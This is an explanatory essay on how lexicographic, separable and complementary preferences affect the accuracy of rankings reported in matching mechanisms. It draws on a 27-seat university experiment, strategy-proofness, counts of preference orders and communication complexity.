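# Lexicographic, separable and complementary preferences, and why the preference domain affects the accuracy of reported rankings

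## What is a truthful report, and what is a preference domain?

Many school districts, universities, hospitals and armies fill their places through a central procedure. Applicants rank the options, and an office applies a fixed rule, called a mechanism, that turns all the rankings into one assignment. The theory behind these procedures usually assumes that an applicant knows her own order and only has to decide whether to reveal it. In practice, the options are often bundles. A university place combines a university, a field of study and a price, and an applicant with firm views on each may still be unable to say whether she would rather study economics for free at a good university or law at full price at a better one.

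How hard she finds that question depends on how the parts combine in her preferences. One part may override the rest (lexicographic preferences), the values of the parts may add up (separable preferences), or the value of one part may depend on another (complementary preferences). To tell whether this affects the lists people hand in, we first need to know what a correct list would be.

### Twenty-seven university seats

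In *Complexity Beyond Incentives*, Hakimov and Khanna (2025) built a small version of the problem for the laboratory. Twenty-seven students compete for 27 seats. The seats differ in three attributes, each with three levels, and there is one seat for each of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations.

| Attribute | Levels and their points |
|---|---|
| University (prestige) | A 500, B 200, C 600 |
| Field of study | 300, 500 and 700, dealt out at random to Economics, Finance and Law |
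| Tuition | none 0, half 250, full 500 |

Each student also receives a formula that turns the points into a score, and the order of the scores is her true ranking. Suppose an invented student, Bea, has the formula 30 × university + 40 × field − 35 × tuition, in a round where Law has 700 points, Economics 500 and Finance 300. Economics at A without tuition scores 15,000 + 20,000 = 35,000. Finance at C without tuition scores 18,000 + 12,000 = 30,000. Law at C with full tuition scores 18,000 + 28,000 − 17,500 = 28,500. So she likes Economics at A best of the three, although C is the more prestigious university and Law is the field with the most points. She has 24 more scores to work out, with an on-screen calculator. Her pay depends only on where her seat stands in her true ranking. She earns 160 yuan for the best seat and five yuan less for each step down, to 30 yuan for the last.

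This is an artificial way to have preferences, but researchers use it because they can't call a report false without knowing the true preferences. Outside the laboratory, those are usually hidden and differ from person to person, as Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023) point out in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*. A student who ranks school A above school B may just like A more. The exceptions are lists that no plausible taste could explain. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, cites applicants in Israel and Hungary who ranked a degree programme without a scholarship above the same programme with one.

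Most laboratory studies avoid the difficulty by attaching a sum of money to each school, say $16 for the best and $2 for the worst. The researchers then know the participant's true ranking, but reporting it is trivial because she can copy the order from her pay table. With Hakimov and Khanna's formula, she has to work out the order herself.

### Rankings, domains and forms

A ranking orders all the options, with no ties. Three seats can be ranked in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, and 27 seats in about 10^28 ways.

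A preference domain is the set of rankings that an analyst assumes a person could have. (The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) uses a broader definition, over whole groups of voters, but notes that most of the literature means the set of allowed individual orders.) The best-known example comes from voting. If a town is choosing between a low, a middle and a high tax rate, it is natural to assume that each voter has a favourite rate and likes the others less the further they are from it. This rules out the two orders that put the middle rate last and leaves four of the six. The smaller the domain, the less a person needs to be asked. In this example, once a voter has said that the low rate is her favourite, her whole order is known.

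The reporting form, which economists also call a message space or a reporting language, is the format in which Bea has to answer. The simplest form for the 27 seats is a ranked list of all 27. In a much shorter form, she would rank the three universities, the three fields and the three tuition levels separately. A computer would then build the full list by sorting on university first, then field, then tuition. This takes nine entries instead of 27, but each short ranking has only six possible orders, so the form can produce only 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the roughly 10^28 possible lists.

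A form is expressive for a domain if a person can use it to state every ranking in that domain. The nine-entry form is expressive for people who always look at the university first, the field second and tuition last, but it cannot express Bea's ranking. She prefers C to A when field and tuition are equal, so she would put C on top. The computer would then place every seat at C above every seat at A, even though she prefers Economics at A to Finance at C. She cannot fill in the nine entries in a way that gets both comparisons right.

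Restricted forms are common in real systems. Bó, Caspari and Khanna (2025), in *Visibly Fair Mechanisms*, describe several:

- Since 2017, new officers of the Indian Administrative Service have ranked five zones of the country, and then the states within each zone. They have no way to compare a state in one zone with a particular state in another.
- Under the 2006 procedure of the US Military Academy, cadets ranked the branches of the Army and noted for each branch whether they would serve longer in return for higher priority. A cadet could not say whether he preferred his first branch with the longer service or his second branch without it.
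- In 23 of China's 31 provinces, as of January 2025, applicants rank colleges and then majors within each college, so that every major at a higher college counts as better than every major at a lower one.

People usually defend such forms on the grounds that they save effort, and the Army kept its 2006 form partly because it thought a joint ranking of branches and terms was too complex. Bó and colleagues give another motive. If applicants never state a comparison, nobody can show from the records that the outcome violated it, so the office is freer to pursue other goals, such as spreading officers across India. Mechanism design theory has a general term for restricting reports in this way. *Simplicity-Expressiveness Tradeoffs in Mechanism Design* (Dütting, Fischer and Parkes, 2011) defines a "simplification" as a restriction of the set of permitted messages that leaves the rule unchanged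 for the messages that remain.

### Serial dictatorship, and why lying does not help

Most of Hakimov and Khanna's experiment uses serial dictatorship. The office serves people in order of priority, for instance by exam mark, and gives each person the highest-ranked seat on her list that is still available.

An example with three people and three seats shows how this works. Ana has the highest mark, Bea the second highest and Carl the lowest. The seats are the three from Bea's sums, and her true order is Economics at A, Finance at C, then Law at C. Ana goes first and takes one seat. Bea doesn't know which one when she writes her list, so she has three possibilities to consider and six lists she could submit.

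| Bea's list | Ana takes Economics | Ana takes Finance | Ana takes Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, Finance, Law (true) | Finance | Economics | Economics |
| Economics, Law, Finance | Law | Economics | Economics |
| Finance, Economics, Law | Finance | Economics | Finance |
| Finance, Law, Economics | Finance | Law | Finance |
| Law, Economics, Finance | Law | Law | Economics |
| Law, Finance, Economics | Law | Law | Finance |

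In every column, Bea's true list gets her the best seat that any list can. She might be tempted to submit the list in the third row, which doesn't put Economics first, because she is sure Ana will take Economics. If she is right, she gets Finance, as she would have with the true list. If Ana takes Law, Bea loses Economics, her favourite, which the true list would have got her.

The same argument works for any number of people. In *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms*, Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas (2022) explain that an applicant cannot influence which places remain when her turn comes, and that listing places in her true order gets her her favourite of them. The mechanism is therefore strategy-proof, meaning that no one can get a better place by misreporting her ranking. In symbols, let P be a person's true ranking, P′ any other ranking she might report, Q everybody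 else's reports and f the place she receives. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every P, P′ and Q, f(P, Q) is at least as good for her, judged by P, as f(P′, Q).

Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, proposed a stricter test. Wherever the truthful strategy first differs from another strategy, the worst outcome of the truthful one must be at least as good as the best outcome of the other. Submitting lists fails this test because Bea's true list may get her Finance while a false one may get her Economics. Picking in turn from the remaining seats passes because she can take the best seat available.

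This assumes that Bea can write down any order. Bó and colleagues prove that when the form limits which orders people can report, serving them by priority no longer guarantees strategy-proofness, and the designer has to meet further conditions to ensure it.

### Why a report may be false

A false report is one that differs from the person's true ranking. Calling it false doesn't accuse the person of dishonesty. Gonczarowski and colleagues avoid the word "truthtelling" because of its moral overtones, and speak of straightforward reporting instead. A person can end up giving a false report in three quite different ways.

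Bea may be unable to work out her ranking. She could make an arithmetic mistake, or run out of patience after ten seats and guess the rest. Outside the laboratory, people have no formula to apply, and they may not yet have a complete ranking to report. Rees-Jones and Shorrer include such incompletely constructed preferences among the explanations they collect for odd lists.

She may also know her ranking but be unable to fit it on the form, as happens to Bea with the nine-entry form. A young American doctor who would be happy with any of 400 residency programmes has the same problem, because the national clearinghouse accepts at most 300 on a list. More than 5,000 programmes were on offer in 2022.

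Finally, she may know her ranking and have a form that lets her report it, but submit a different one because she thinks she will get a better result. That belief is wrong under a strategy-proof mechanism but can be right under others. Some school systems have used immediate acceptance, under which a family that ranks an unattainable school first may find its next choices already full. It makes sense to be cautious about the first choice under that rule, and people may remain cautious under mechanisms where this can only hurt them.

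*Experimental School Choice with Parents* (Freer, Klein and Ortega, 2026) comes close to isolating this last kind of error. Its subjects ranked seven schools, and the experimenters set how much money each school was worth to each subject, up to £55 for the top choice, so there was little to work out. Under deferred acceptance, a strategy-proof rule widely used for school admissions, only 26% of parents and 22% of students reported truthfully, although 88% of subjects passed the comprehension quizzes. Difficulty in working out their preferences can hardly explain such low rates. The others may not all have been trying to outwit the rule. Rees-Jones and Shorrer discuss theories in which people dislike being disappointed, and someone who wants to avoid getting her hopes up about an unlikely school can rank it low even if she understands the rule. Like someone trying to outwit the rule, she changes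 her list because of the mechanism, not because ranking is difficult.

You usually can't tell from a single list why it is wrong. If Bea puts Finance above Economics, she may have miscalculated, or she may have been ranking tactically because of Ana. Hakimov and Khanna separate the two explanations by also running a version with no seats to win. Participants fill in the full 27-line list and earn more the closer it is to their true ranking, so tactics neither help nor appear to help.

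### Measuring how false a report is

Counting the people whose list is exactly right makes sense with seven schools. With 27 seats, almost nobody gets the whole list right, and a list with one mistake would count the same as a list filled in at random. Hakimov and Khanna therefore use two other measures.

The Kendall distance is the share of pairs of options that the reported ranking puts in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C, D and the report is B, A, D, C, then two of the six pairs are wrong (A with B, and C with D) and the distance is 2/6, or 0.33. A distance of 0 means the report matches the true order, and 1 means it reverses that order completely. Twenty-seven seats make 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 pairs, so a distance of 0.04, the lowest average in the experiment, means about 14 wrong pairs. A list in random order gets each pair right half the time, so a report that carries no information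 has an average distance of 0.50.

Choice accuracy is the share of cases in which a person's report, or her direct choice, picks the seat that is truly best for her among those still available when her turn comes. The random benchmark is much lower here. Somebody with a random list who faces k remaining seats picks the best one with probability 1/k. When 27 people take 27 seats in turn, the menus shrink from 27 seats to one, and the average of 1/k over all the turns is 0.144, or about 14%. More than half of that figure comes from the last five people, who choose from five seats or fewer.

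The two measures can disagree. When Bea hands in "Finance, Economics, Law" and Ana has taken Economics, one of Bea's three pairs is wrong, a Kendall distance of 0.33, but her choice counts as accurate because Finance was the best seat she could still have had. The disagreement can be larger on the long list. A student who moves her favourite seat from line 1 to line 15 gets 14 pairs wrong, a distance of 0.040. A student whose only mistake is to list her six least favourite seats in reverse gets 15 pairs wrong, a distance of 0.043. If each is first in line, the student who moved her favourite seat misses it, while the other gets hers, because reversing the last six seats can matter only once her 21 favourites have all gone.

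Choice accuracy also has the practical advantage that it can be measured under both procedures, so it allows a comparison between them. Kendall distance can't be computed when people pick seats in turn, because each person makes a single choice and never writes a list.

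## How do lexicographic, separable and complementary preferences differ?

Bea's preferences are separable because her formula, 30 × university + 40 × field − 35 × tuition, adds up one contribution per attribute. Hakimov and Khanna produce the other two domains by changing the formula. Spacing the weights far apart makes the preferences lexicographic, and adding a term that multiplies the university's points by the tuition points creates what they call complementarities. Here are Bea's three seats again, scored in all three ways, where U, F and T are the points for the university, the field and the tuition.

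| Seat | 30U + 40F − 35T | 100U + 10F − T | 30U + 40F − 35T + 0.05UT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics at A, no tuition | 35,000 | 55,000 | 35,000 |
| Finance at C, no tuition | 30,000 | 63,000 | 30,000 |
| Law at C, full tuition | 28,500 | 66,500 | 43,500 |

The widely spaced weights reverse her ranking because she now prefers C to A regardless of what comes with it. The product term moves Law at C from last place to first because full tuition bothers her far less at a prestigious university.

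Different formulas can also give the same ranking. For example, doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged. Since people report rankings, the definitions have to be about rankings, and a formula is only a convenient way to produce one.

### Lexicographic preferences

Someone with lexicographic preferences ranks options the way a dictionary orders words, by the first letter and then by later letters only to break ties. She ranks the attributes by importance and the levels within each attribute from best to worst. To compare two options, she finds the most important attribute on which they differ and prefers the option with the better level there.

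A person with lexicographic preferences would accept a one-step improvement in her most important attribute even if everything else became as bad as possible. The same must hold for each following attribute when the more important ones are held fixed. *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance* (2011), which cites Peter Fishburn's 1974 survey of lexicographic orders, gives the conditions for four attributes: A has to outweigh B, C and D combined, B has to outweigh C and D combined, and C has to outweigh D.

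According to that work, a lexicographic order is too strong an assumption in most cases. Hosseini and Larson (2015), in *Strategyproof Quota Mechanisms for Multiple Assignment Problems*, are more favourable and cite evidence that people choose lexicographically when making purchases and judging job candidates. The two views are compatible, because a car buyer who looks at price first may be using a shortcut that she would drop if the cheapest car were terrible in every other way.

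With finitely many levels, a sum of scores can always reproduce a lexicographic order, provided each attribute's smallest step adds more than the largest possible changes in all lower-ranked attributes combined. In the formula 100U + 10F − T, the smallest step in prestige, from A to C, is 100 points and adds 10,000 to the score. The best possible changes in field and tuition add only 4,500 combined, 10 × 400 = 4,000 from field and 500 from tuition. One step in field adds 2,000, which is also more than the 500 from tuition. Lexicographic preferences are therefore a special case of additive ones, with very unequal weights.

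Restricting attributes to finitely many levels guarantees that scores can represent a lexicographic order. Suppose instead that prestige and tuition could both take any value on a continuous scale. Each value of prestige would need its own interval of scores to leave room for the different tuition levels, and the intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more values of prestige than there are fractions, so no scoring can represent the order.

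### Two meanings of "separable"

In *A Note on Separability in Demand Analysis*, Uzawa and Goldman (1964) were already trying to clarify three different concepts of separability. For ranking seats, the distinction that matters is between weakly and additively separable preferences.

Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of each attribute's levels is the same whatever the other attributes are. If Bea prefers C to A for a free place in law, she must also prefer C to A for a full-price place in finance, and the same has to hold for fields and tuition levels. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, give the formal condition, known as preferential independence. Let x and x′ be two levels of one attribute, and let y and y′ be two combinations of levels for all the others. The attribute is independent of the rest if, for every choice of these,

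(x, y) is better than (x′, y) exactly when (x, y′) is better than (x′, y′).

Preferences are weakly separable when every single attribute passes this test. Feng (2025), in *Efficiency in Multiple-Type Housing Markets*, simply calls such preferences "separable".

People often talk about their tastes in this way. Boutilier and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who told his wife while they were choosing furniture that a round table was better than a square one, meaning a square one of similar height, wood and price. They point out that such statements leave trade-offs open. If you like round better than square and oak better than pine, a round oak table is your favourite and a square pine one comes last, but we can't tell whether you prefer round pine or square oak.

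Preferences are additively separable if each level of each attribute can be given a score such that one option is better than another exactly when its scores have the higher sum. In symbols, x is better than y if and only if v₁(x₁) + … + vₙ(xₙ) > v₁(y₁) + … + vₙ(yₙ). The scores are proportional to points in Bea's formula, but they don't have to be. From here on, "separable" means additively separable, as it does in Hakimov and Khanna's usage.

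Every additive order is weakly separable. If two seats differ only in the university, their field and tuition scores are equal and cancel out, so Bea's preference depends only on the university scores. Likewise, if two seats share a university, its score cancels out, so the university can't affect how Bea trades field against tuition.

One way to test whether preferences are separable is to take two options that share the same level of some attribute, change both to the same new level, and see whether the preference between them flips. A single flip proves that no sum of scores for the individual attributes can produce the ranking.

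Bea's formula with the product term fails. The terms involving tuition sum to −(35 − 0.05U)T, so each point of tuition subtracts 25 at B, 10 at A and 5 at C. She dislikes tuition everywhere and always likes prestige, so her preferences are still weakly separable. If she must choose between a 500-point field at full tuition and a 300-point field for free, both at the same university, the better field adds 40 × 200 = 8,000. Full tuition subtracts 12,500 at B and 2,500 at C, so she takes the free place at B and the better field at C.

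A larger product term can also break weak separability. If its coefficient is 0.1 instead of 0.05, higher tuition still makes a seat at B less attractive but makes one at A or C more attractive, so her ranking of the tuition levels depends on the university. Hakimov and Khanna draw this coefficient from −5 to 5, a range in which the product nearly always outweighs the plain tuition term.

A product in the scoring formula doesn't prove that preferences are non-separable. Scoring seats by U × F gives the same ranking as scoring them by log U + log F, which is a sum. The evidence for non-separability is a flip in the ranking itself.

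### Counting the orders of eight options

The smallest case that shows all the differences in how much each assumption rules out has three yes/no attributes. P stands for a prestigious university rather than an ordinary one, L for law rather than economics, and N for no tuition rather than full tuition. Each option's name lists the attributes it has, so PN is economics at the prestigious university for free, and "none" is economics at the ordinary university at full price. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 options, and 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 40,320 ways to rank them without ties.

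| Domain | Number of orders | An order that belongs to it but not to the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | 48 | PLN, PL, PN, P, LN, L, N, none |
| Additively separable | 96 | PLN, PL, PN, LN, P, L, N, none |
| Weakly separable | 384 | PLN, PL, PN, LN, P, N, L, none |
| All strict orders | 40,320 | PLN, PL, PN, P, N, none, LN, L |

The weakly separable order in the table is the additive one with L and N swapped near the end, and that swap makes it non-additive. PL ranks above PN, so at the prestigious university this person cares more about studying law than about free tuition. N ranks above L, so at the ordinary university she cares more about free tuition. The order is still weakly separable because she always prefers prestige to no prestige, law to economics and free tuition to full price.

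There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to choose the better level of each attribute in a weakly separable order. If the better levels are P, L and N, then PLN comes first and "none" comes last. A one-letter option ranks below both two-letter options that contain it, so second and third place must go to two-letter options, which can be chosen and ordered in 3 × 2 = 6 ways. Suppose they are PL and PN. If LN is fourth, P, L and N can follow in any of six orders. P can also be fourth, since PL and PN are already placed. LN must then be fifth, and L and N can follow in either order, which gives two more. This makes 6 × (6 + 2) = 48 orders for each choice of better levels, and 8 × 48 = 384 weakly separable orders in total.

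For the additive orders, keep P, L and N as the better levels and let p, l and n be the scores they add. The three scores can be ranked by size in six ways. If p is the largest and n the smallest, PL ranks above PN and PN above LN, while P ranks above L and L above N. Only the order of P and LN remains open, and it depends on whether p is larger than l + n. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 put P ahead, while scores of 4, 3 and 2 put LN ahead. Each of the six rankings of the scores therefore allows two preference orders, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 orders, or 8 × 12 = 96 across all eight choices of better levels.

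A lexicographic order requires p to be larger than l + n, so only one of those two possibilities remains. There are six orders of importance and eight choices of better levels, which makes 48 lexicographic orders.

Weak separability rules out more than 99% of all orders, but it still allows four times as many as additivity does.

### Is a ranking without flips always additive?

With three yes/no attributes, P, L and N, there are 48 possible orders of the eight bundles if adding an attribute always improves a bundle. Preferences are separable if a level shared by two bundles can't affect which one ranks higher, so if L beats N, PL must also beat PN. Only 12 of the 48 orders meet this condition, and all 12 can be represented by giving each attribute a value and ranking bundles by the sum.

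For attributes that vary continuously, such as quantities of goods, *Topological Methods in Cardinal Utility Theory* (Debreu, 1959) gives the classic conditions for additive scores. If at least three attributes matter and every group of attributes is independent of the rest, additive scores exist and are unique apart from the choice of unit and zero point. Not every group has to be checked, because a theorem W. M. Gorman published in 1968 shows that if two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, so is the group made by joining them. *Notes on separable preferences* (1984) gives examples in which the theorem fails under a looser, "nonstrict" notion of independence.

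Neither result carries over to attributes with only a few levels. Bjorkman, Gravelle and Hodge (2018), in *Cubic Preferences and the Character Admissibility Problem*, note that with yes/no questions the overlap of two independent groups is always independent, but their union may not be. According to *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not*, independence guarantees additive scores only if at least three attributes are "solvable", meaning roughly that they have enough levels to offset a change in another attribute exactly. Three universities, three fields and three tuition levels are too few for that.

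The guarantee first fails for yes/no attributes when there are five of them. Maclagan, in *Boolean Term Orders and the Root System B_n*, gives a ranking with no flips that nevertheless has no additive scores. Number the attributes 1 to 5 and name each option by the attributes on which it has the better level. The ranking includes these four preferences:

- 12 over 4
- 14 over 23
- 24 over 15
- 35 over 124

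If scores existed, the four preferred options would have a higher total than the four rejected ones. But each side contains attributes 1, 2 and 4 twice and attributes 3 and 5 once, so the two totals would have to be equal, which is a contradiction. Maclagan credits Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg with first showing, in 1959, that such orders exist.

Flip-free orders that are not additive are rare when there are few attributes. Treating orders that differ only in how the attributes are numbered as the same, Maclagan finds 546 flip-free orders for five attributes, of which 516 are additive. For seven attributes, there are 560,043,206 flip-free orders, of which 214,580,603 are additive, or fewer than two in five. Finding no flips in someone's answers is therefore good evidence of separable preferences when there are three or four yes/no attributes, but weaker evidence when there are many.

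### When the ranking of levels itself changes

Preferences are non-separable when no sum of scores can represent them. In mild cases, such as Bea's with the small product term, only the trade-offs depend on other attributes. In stronger cases, the ranking of a single attribute's levels also depends on other attributes. For example, Bjorkman and colleagues mention a voter who supports a higher property tax only if a road improvement scheme also passes.

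Boutilier and colleagues designed CP-nets (conditional preference networks) to record this sort of dependence. For each attribute, the person names the other attributes that affect her ranking of its levels. She then ranks those levels once for each combination of the other attributes' levels. A diagram shows the dependencies as arrows. In their example, a diner always prefers fish soup to vegetable soup, but wants white wine with the fish and red with the vegetables, so the only arrow runs from soup to wine.

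In this case her answers determine the whole order. She prefers fish with white to fish with red, and vegetable with red to vegetable with white. She also ranks fish with red above vegetable with red, because she prefers fish soup when the wine is the same. Her order from best to worst is therefore fish with white, fish with red, vegetable with red, and vegetable with white.

A CP-net usually does not determine every comparison, because it records preferences only with other things equal. A CP-net on the attributes P, L and N with no arrows records only which level of each attribute is better, and all 48 orders counted above for those better levels are consistent with it.

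### Conditionally lexicographic preferences

An applicant may care about the university above all and still rank fields differently at different universities. Such preferences are conditionally lexicographic. For example, she may prefer any seat at C to any seat at A, but favor law at C, which has a famous law faculty, and economics at A, where the economists are better. She can report these preferences exactly on the Chinese forms, where applicants rank colleges and then majors within each college, but not on a form that allows only one ranking of fields.

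*The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences* (2022) represents such preferences as trees. The most important attribute is at the root, with a ranking of its levels. Each branch stands for one level and leads to the next attribute, with a ranking that applies only on that branch. Different branches may lead to different attributes. For example, a student might consider the field next if the university is prestigious and the tuition next if it isn't.

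Terminology varies here too. *Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* (2021), in which each person receives a car and a house, calls preferences lexicographic even when a person's ranking of houses depends on which car they receive.

The last order in the table of eight options is conditionally lexicographic. The person puts the prestigious university first, then prefers law if she gets in there and economics if she doesn't. Of the 40,320 possible orders, 1,536 are of this kind. There are three choices for the most important attribute, which splits the eight options into two halves of four, and two choices for its better level. Within each half, there are two choices for the next attribute, two for its better level, and two for the better level of the last attribute on each of the two remaining branches, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 orders. The total is therefore 3 × 2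 × 16 × 16 = 1,536.

They include the 48 lexicographic orders, which are the ones whose branches are all alike. The other 1,488 are non-separable. So a person can badly fail the test for separable preferences and still compare any two seats one attribute at a time.

### Bundles of objects

Much of the matching literature is about people who receive several objects, such as courses or work shifts. The same definitions apply if you treat receiving each object as a yes/no attribute. With three objects there are again eight options, from all three down to nothing.

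Preferences are monotonic if adding objects to a bundle always improves it. They are responsive if replacing an object in a bundle with a better one always improves the bundle. Formally, for any bundle X that contains neither y nor z, X with y is better than X with z exactly when y alone is better than z alone. *Axioms for Top Trading Cycles in Multi-Object Reallocation* (Coreno and Feng, 2026) takes this definition of responsiveness from earlier work by Alvin Roth.

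The counts for the eight options also apply to the eight bundles formed from three objects. If every object is desirable, there are 48 monotonic orders of the bundles, of which 12 are also responsive and six are lexicographic. With three objects, preferences that are both monotonic and responsive are additive. Responsiveness alone does not determine whether the best object is preferred to the other two combined. A hospital with responsive preferences can rank individual doctors without deciding whether it would rather have one excellent doctor or two good junior ones.

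Coreno and Feng give the example of someone who prefers Champagne to Bordeaux with oysters, but Bordeaux to Champagne otherwise. Such preferences aren't responsive, but they can still be conditionally lexicographic. Coreno and Feng show that a preference is lexicographic exactly when it is both conditionally lexicographic and responsive.

### Complements and substitutes

Two objects are complements if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, like a camera and its memory card. They are substitutes if they are worth less together than that sum, like a train ticket and a bus ticket for the same journey. Both can make preferences non-separable, so "non-separable" is a broader term than "complementary".

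Substitutes can make the ranking of two items flip, even when no two items are complements. For example, someone might value tea at 6, coffee at 5 and a biscuit at 3. She values tea and coffee together at only 7, because she won't drink much of both, but she values tea and a biscuit at the full 9. She therefore prefers coffee to a biscuit when she has neither tea nor anything else, but prefers the biscuit once she has tea.

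Complements can cause the same flip. Suppose a second person values tea and coffee together at the full 11, but values tea and a biscuit together at 12 because he loves biscuits with tea. Like the first person, he prefers coffee to a biscuit when he has no tea, and a biscuit to coffee when he does. You can't tell from these comparisons alone which person has the substitutes and which has the complements.

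It gets worse if all you have is a ranking. Take two objects, A and B, with the order both, A, B, nothing. Each of these scorings fits:

| Both | A | B | Nothing | A and B would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | independent |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 | complements |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 | substitutes |

The labels make sense only if the scores measure something, such as what a person would pay. But a flip is visible in the ranking itself, so it shows that the attributes interact in some way, whatever the scores are.

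The ranking can also hide that complementarity is mutual. *The Voter Basis and the Admissibility of Tree Characters* (2018) describes a shopper whose preference for burgers is separable while her preference for buns is not. Suppose a burger alone is worth 5 to her, a bun alone −1 because it clutters the kitchen, and the two together 8. A bun adds 3 if she has a burger, and a burger adds 9 if she has a bun, so each is worth 4 more with the other than alone. The ranking hides this because she wants the burger with or without a bun, but wants the bun only with a burger.

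For attributes such as tuition, the label also depends on which end of the scale counts as "more". In Bea's formula with the positive product term, prestige and high tuition are complements. If we instead measure tuition by the discount she gets, her ranking and scores stay the same, but prestige and a large discount are substitutes, because a discount is worth less to her at C than at B. Hakimov and Khanna use "complementarities" for product terms of either sign, so their results for that domain are about interactions in general.

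Matching theorists also use "substitutes" loosely. Coreno and Feng describe the lexicographic and responsive domains as ones in which objects behave like substitutes, even though under additive preferences each object adds the same value whatever else the person has. They need the objects not to be complements. *On Truthful Mechanisms without Pareto-efficiency* (Babaioff and Manaker Morag, 2024) shows that additive values are both submodular, meaning that an object never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, and super-additive, meaning that a bundle is worth at least as much as its parts combined. Additive values are therefore the borderline case between substitutes and complements, and lexicographic orders are a special case of the rankings that additive values produce.

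## Why is ranking harder when attributes trade off or interact?

The preference domain determines how much information a ranking contains, and so how many questions a person has to answer before her ranking is known. It also determines how much thought each answer takes.

### How many answers does a ranking take?

Suppose you try to discover someone's ranking of the 27 seats by showing her two seats at a time and asking which she prefers. In the worst case, each answer rules out at most half of the rankings that are still possible, so 93 answers can distinguish at most 2^93 rankings, or about 9.9 × 10^27. There are 27! = 27 × 26 × … × 1 possible rankings, or about 10.9 × 10^27. So if you assume nothing about her preferences, you need at least 94 answers in the worst case.

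If you know that her preferences are lexicographic, you need far fewer questions. There are six ways to rank the levels of each attribute and six ways to rank the attributes by importance, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296 possible orders. Three questions are enough to rank three universities, so nine are enough to rank the levels of all three attributes. Three more establish the order of importance. For example, you could ask whether she prefers the best university with the worst field or the worst university with the best field, at the same tuition. After at most 12 answers, a computer could fill in all 27 lines for her.

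The amount of information people must report grows much faster when they receive packages of items. With L items there are 2^L − 1 non-empty packages, and if the items interact, the value of a package doesn't follow from the values of its parts. Milgrom (2017), in *Assignment Messages and Exchanges*, gives the example of an auction where the US Federal Communications Commission offered 1,132 radio spectrum licences. A bidder reporting a value for every subset would have had to send 2^1132 values, a number with 341 digits.

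Hospitals hiring doctors have a smaller version of the problem. A hospital that interviews 50 candidates for 10 openings could end up with any of about 13 billion groups of ten or fewer doctors. It can't rank them all, so the National Resident Matching Program, the American clearinghouse for medical residencies, asks only for the number of openings and a ranked list of the candidates. That is enough if the hospital's preferences are responsive, meaning that replacing a doctor with a better one always improves the group. But a hospital that wants either of two surgeons and has no use for both can't express that preference in a ranked list of individual candidates.

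In his lecture *The Promise and Problems of (Auction) Market Design*, Milgrom (2009) partly defended such short reports. If a hospital could get a group of doctors with a more elaborate report, it could also get them by putting them at the top of its list. But to do this, the hospital would have to know beforehand which group it can get.

Asking only selected questions does not, in general, avoid the need for long reports. Nisan and Segal (2006) prove this in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, even when everybody answers truthfully and later questions can depend on earlier answers over any number of rounds. A procedure that always finds the allocation with the highest total value must still reveal a price for each of the 2^L − 1 packages that can be formed from L items. With 30 items, that is more than a billion prices.

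To find the best way to divide items between two people, an office may have to learn the first person's value for every possible package. Suppose that whatever package he takes, the second person values the remaining items at exactly 100 minus his value for that package. Every division is then worth 100 in total. If he valued one package slightly more, giving him that package would become the only best division. An office that hadn't learned his value for that package couldn't know this.

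Assumptions about preferences reduce the burden only if they are strong enough. Nisan and Segal show that if the items are substitutes in a strict technical sense, one price per item is enough and the communication stays manageable. If we assume only that an item never adds more value to a larger package than to a smaller one, the communication needed again grows exponentially.

In practice, auctioneers work with incomplete information. *Bayesian Optimization-Based Combinatorial Assignment* (Weissteiner, Heiss and colleagues, 2022) covers auctions that ask each bidder about a limited number of packages, such as 100. A machine-learning model estimates the bidder's values for the other packages and helps choose what to ask next, but these auctions can't guarantee the best allocation.

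Milgrom's argument in these works is about the length of reports, though researchers sometimes cite him for a different claim, that non-separable preferences make options harder to compare. A hospital could find it easy to compare any two groups of doctors and still have far too many groups to rank. In his lecture, he calls this the "message length problem", and his main remedy is to let bidders describe their preferences with a few parameters. An earlier version of his article on assignment messages, Milgrom (2008), shows that any equilibrium of an exchange with such shortened messages is also an equilibrium of the exchange without the restriction. Milgrom (2011), in *Critical Issues in the Practice of Market Design*, lists the ways participants communicate with markets among the fundamental issues that auction designers have had to revisit.

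Each student receives one of the 27 seats, so a complete report is a list of 27 lines whether her preferences are lexicographic, separable or complementary. If one kind of preference leads to more mistakes, the reason must be the work of producing the list rather than its length.

### Which pairs of seats need weighing?

Two seats are easy to compare when one dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. Someone with weakly separable preferences can compare them using only her ranking of each attribute's levels. She has to weigh one attribute against another only when each seat is better on some attribute.

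To count both kinds, we can sort the 351 pairs by the number of attributes on which the two seats differ.

- **One attribute.** There are three attributes that could differ, three pairs of levels for that attribute, and nine combinations of the other two. This makes 3 × 3 × 9 = 81 pairs, and one seat dominates in all of them.
- **Two attributes.** There are three choices for the attribute that stays the same and three levels it can have. Each of the other two attributes has three pairs of levels, and there are two ways to match those up. This makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 162 pairs. In half of them, one seat has both of the better levels.
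- **Three attributes.** There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose a pair of levels for each attribute, and four ways to divide those levels between two seats. This makes 108 pairs. In only one of the four divisions does a single seat get all three better levels.

| The seats differ in | Pairs | Settled by the level rankings | Left to weigh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| Two attributes | 162 | 81 | 81 |
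| Three attributes | 108 | 27 | 81 |
| Total | 351 | 189 | 162 |

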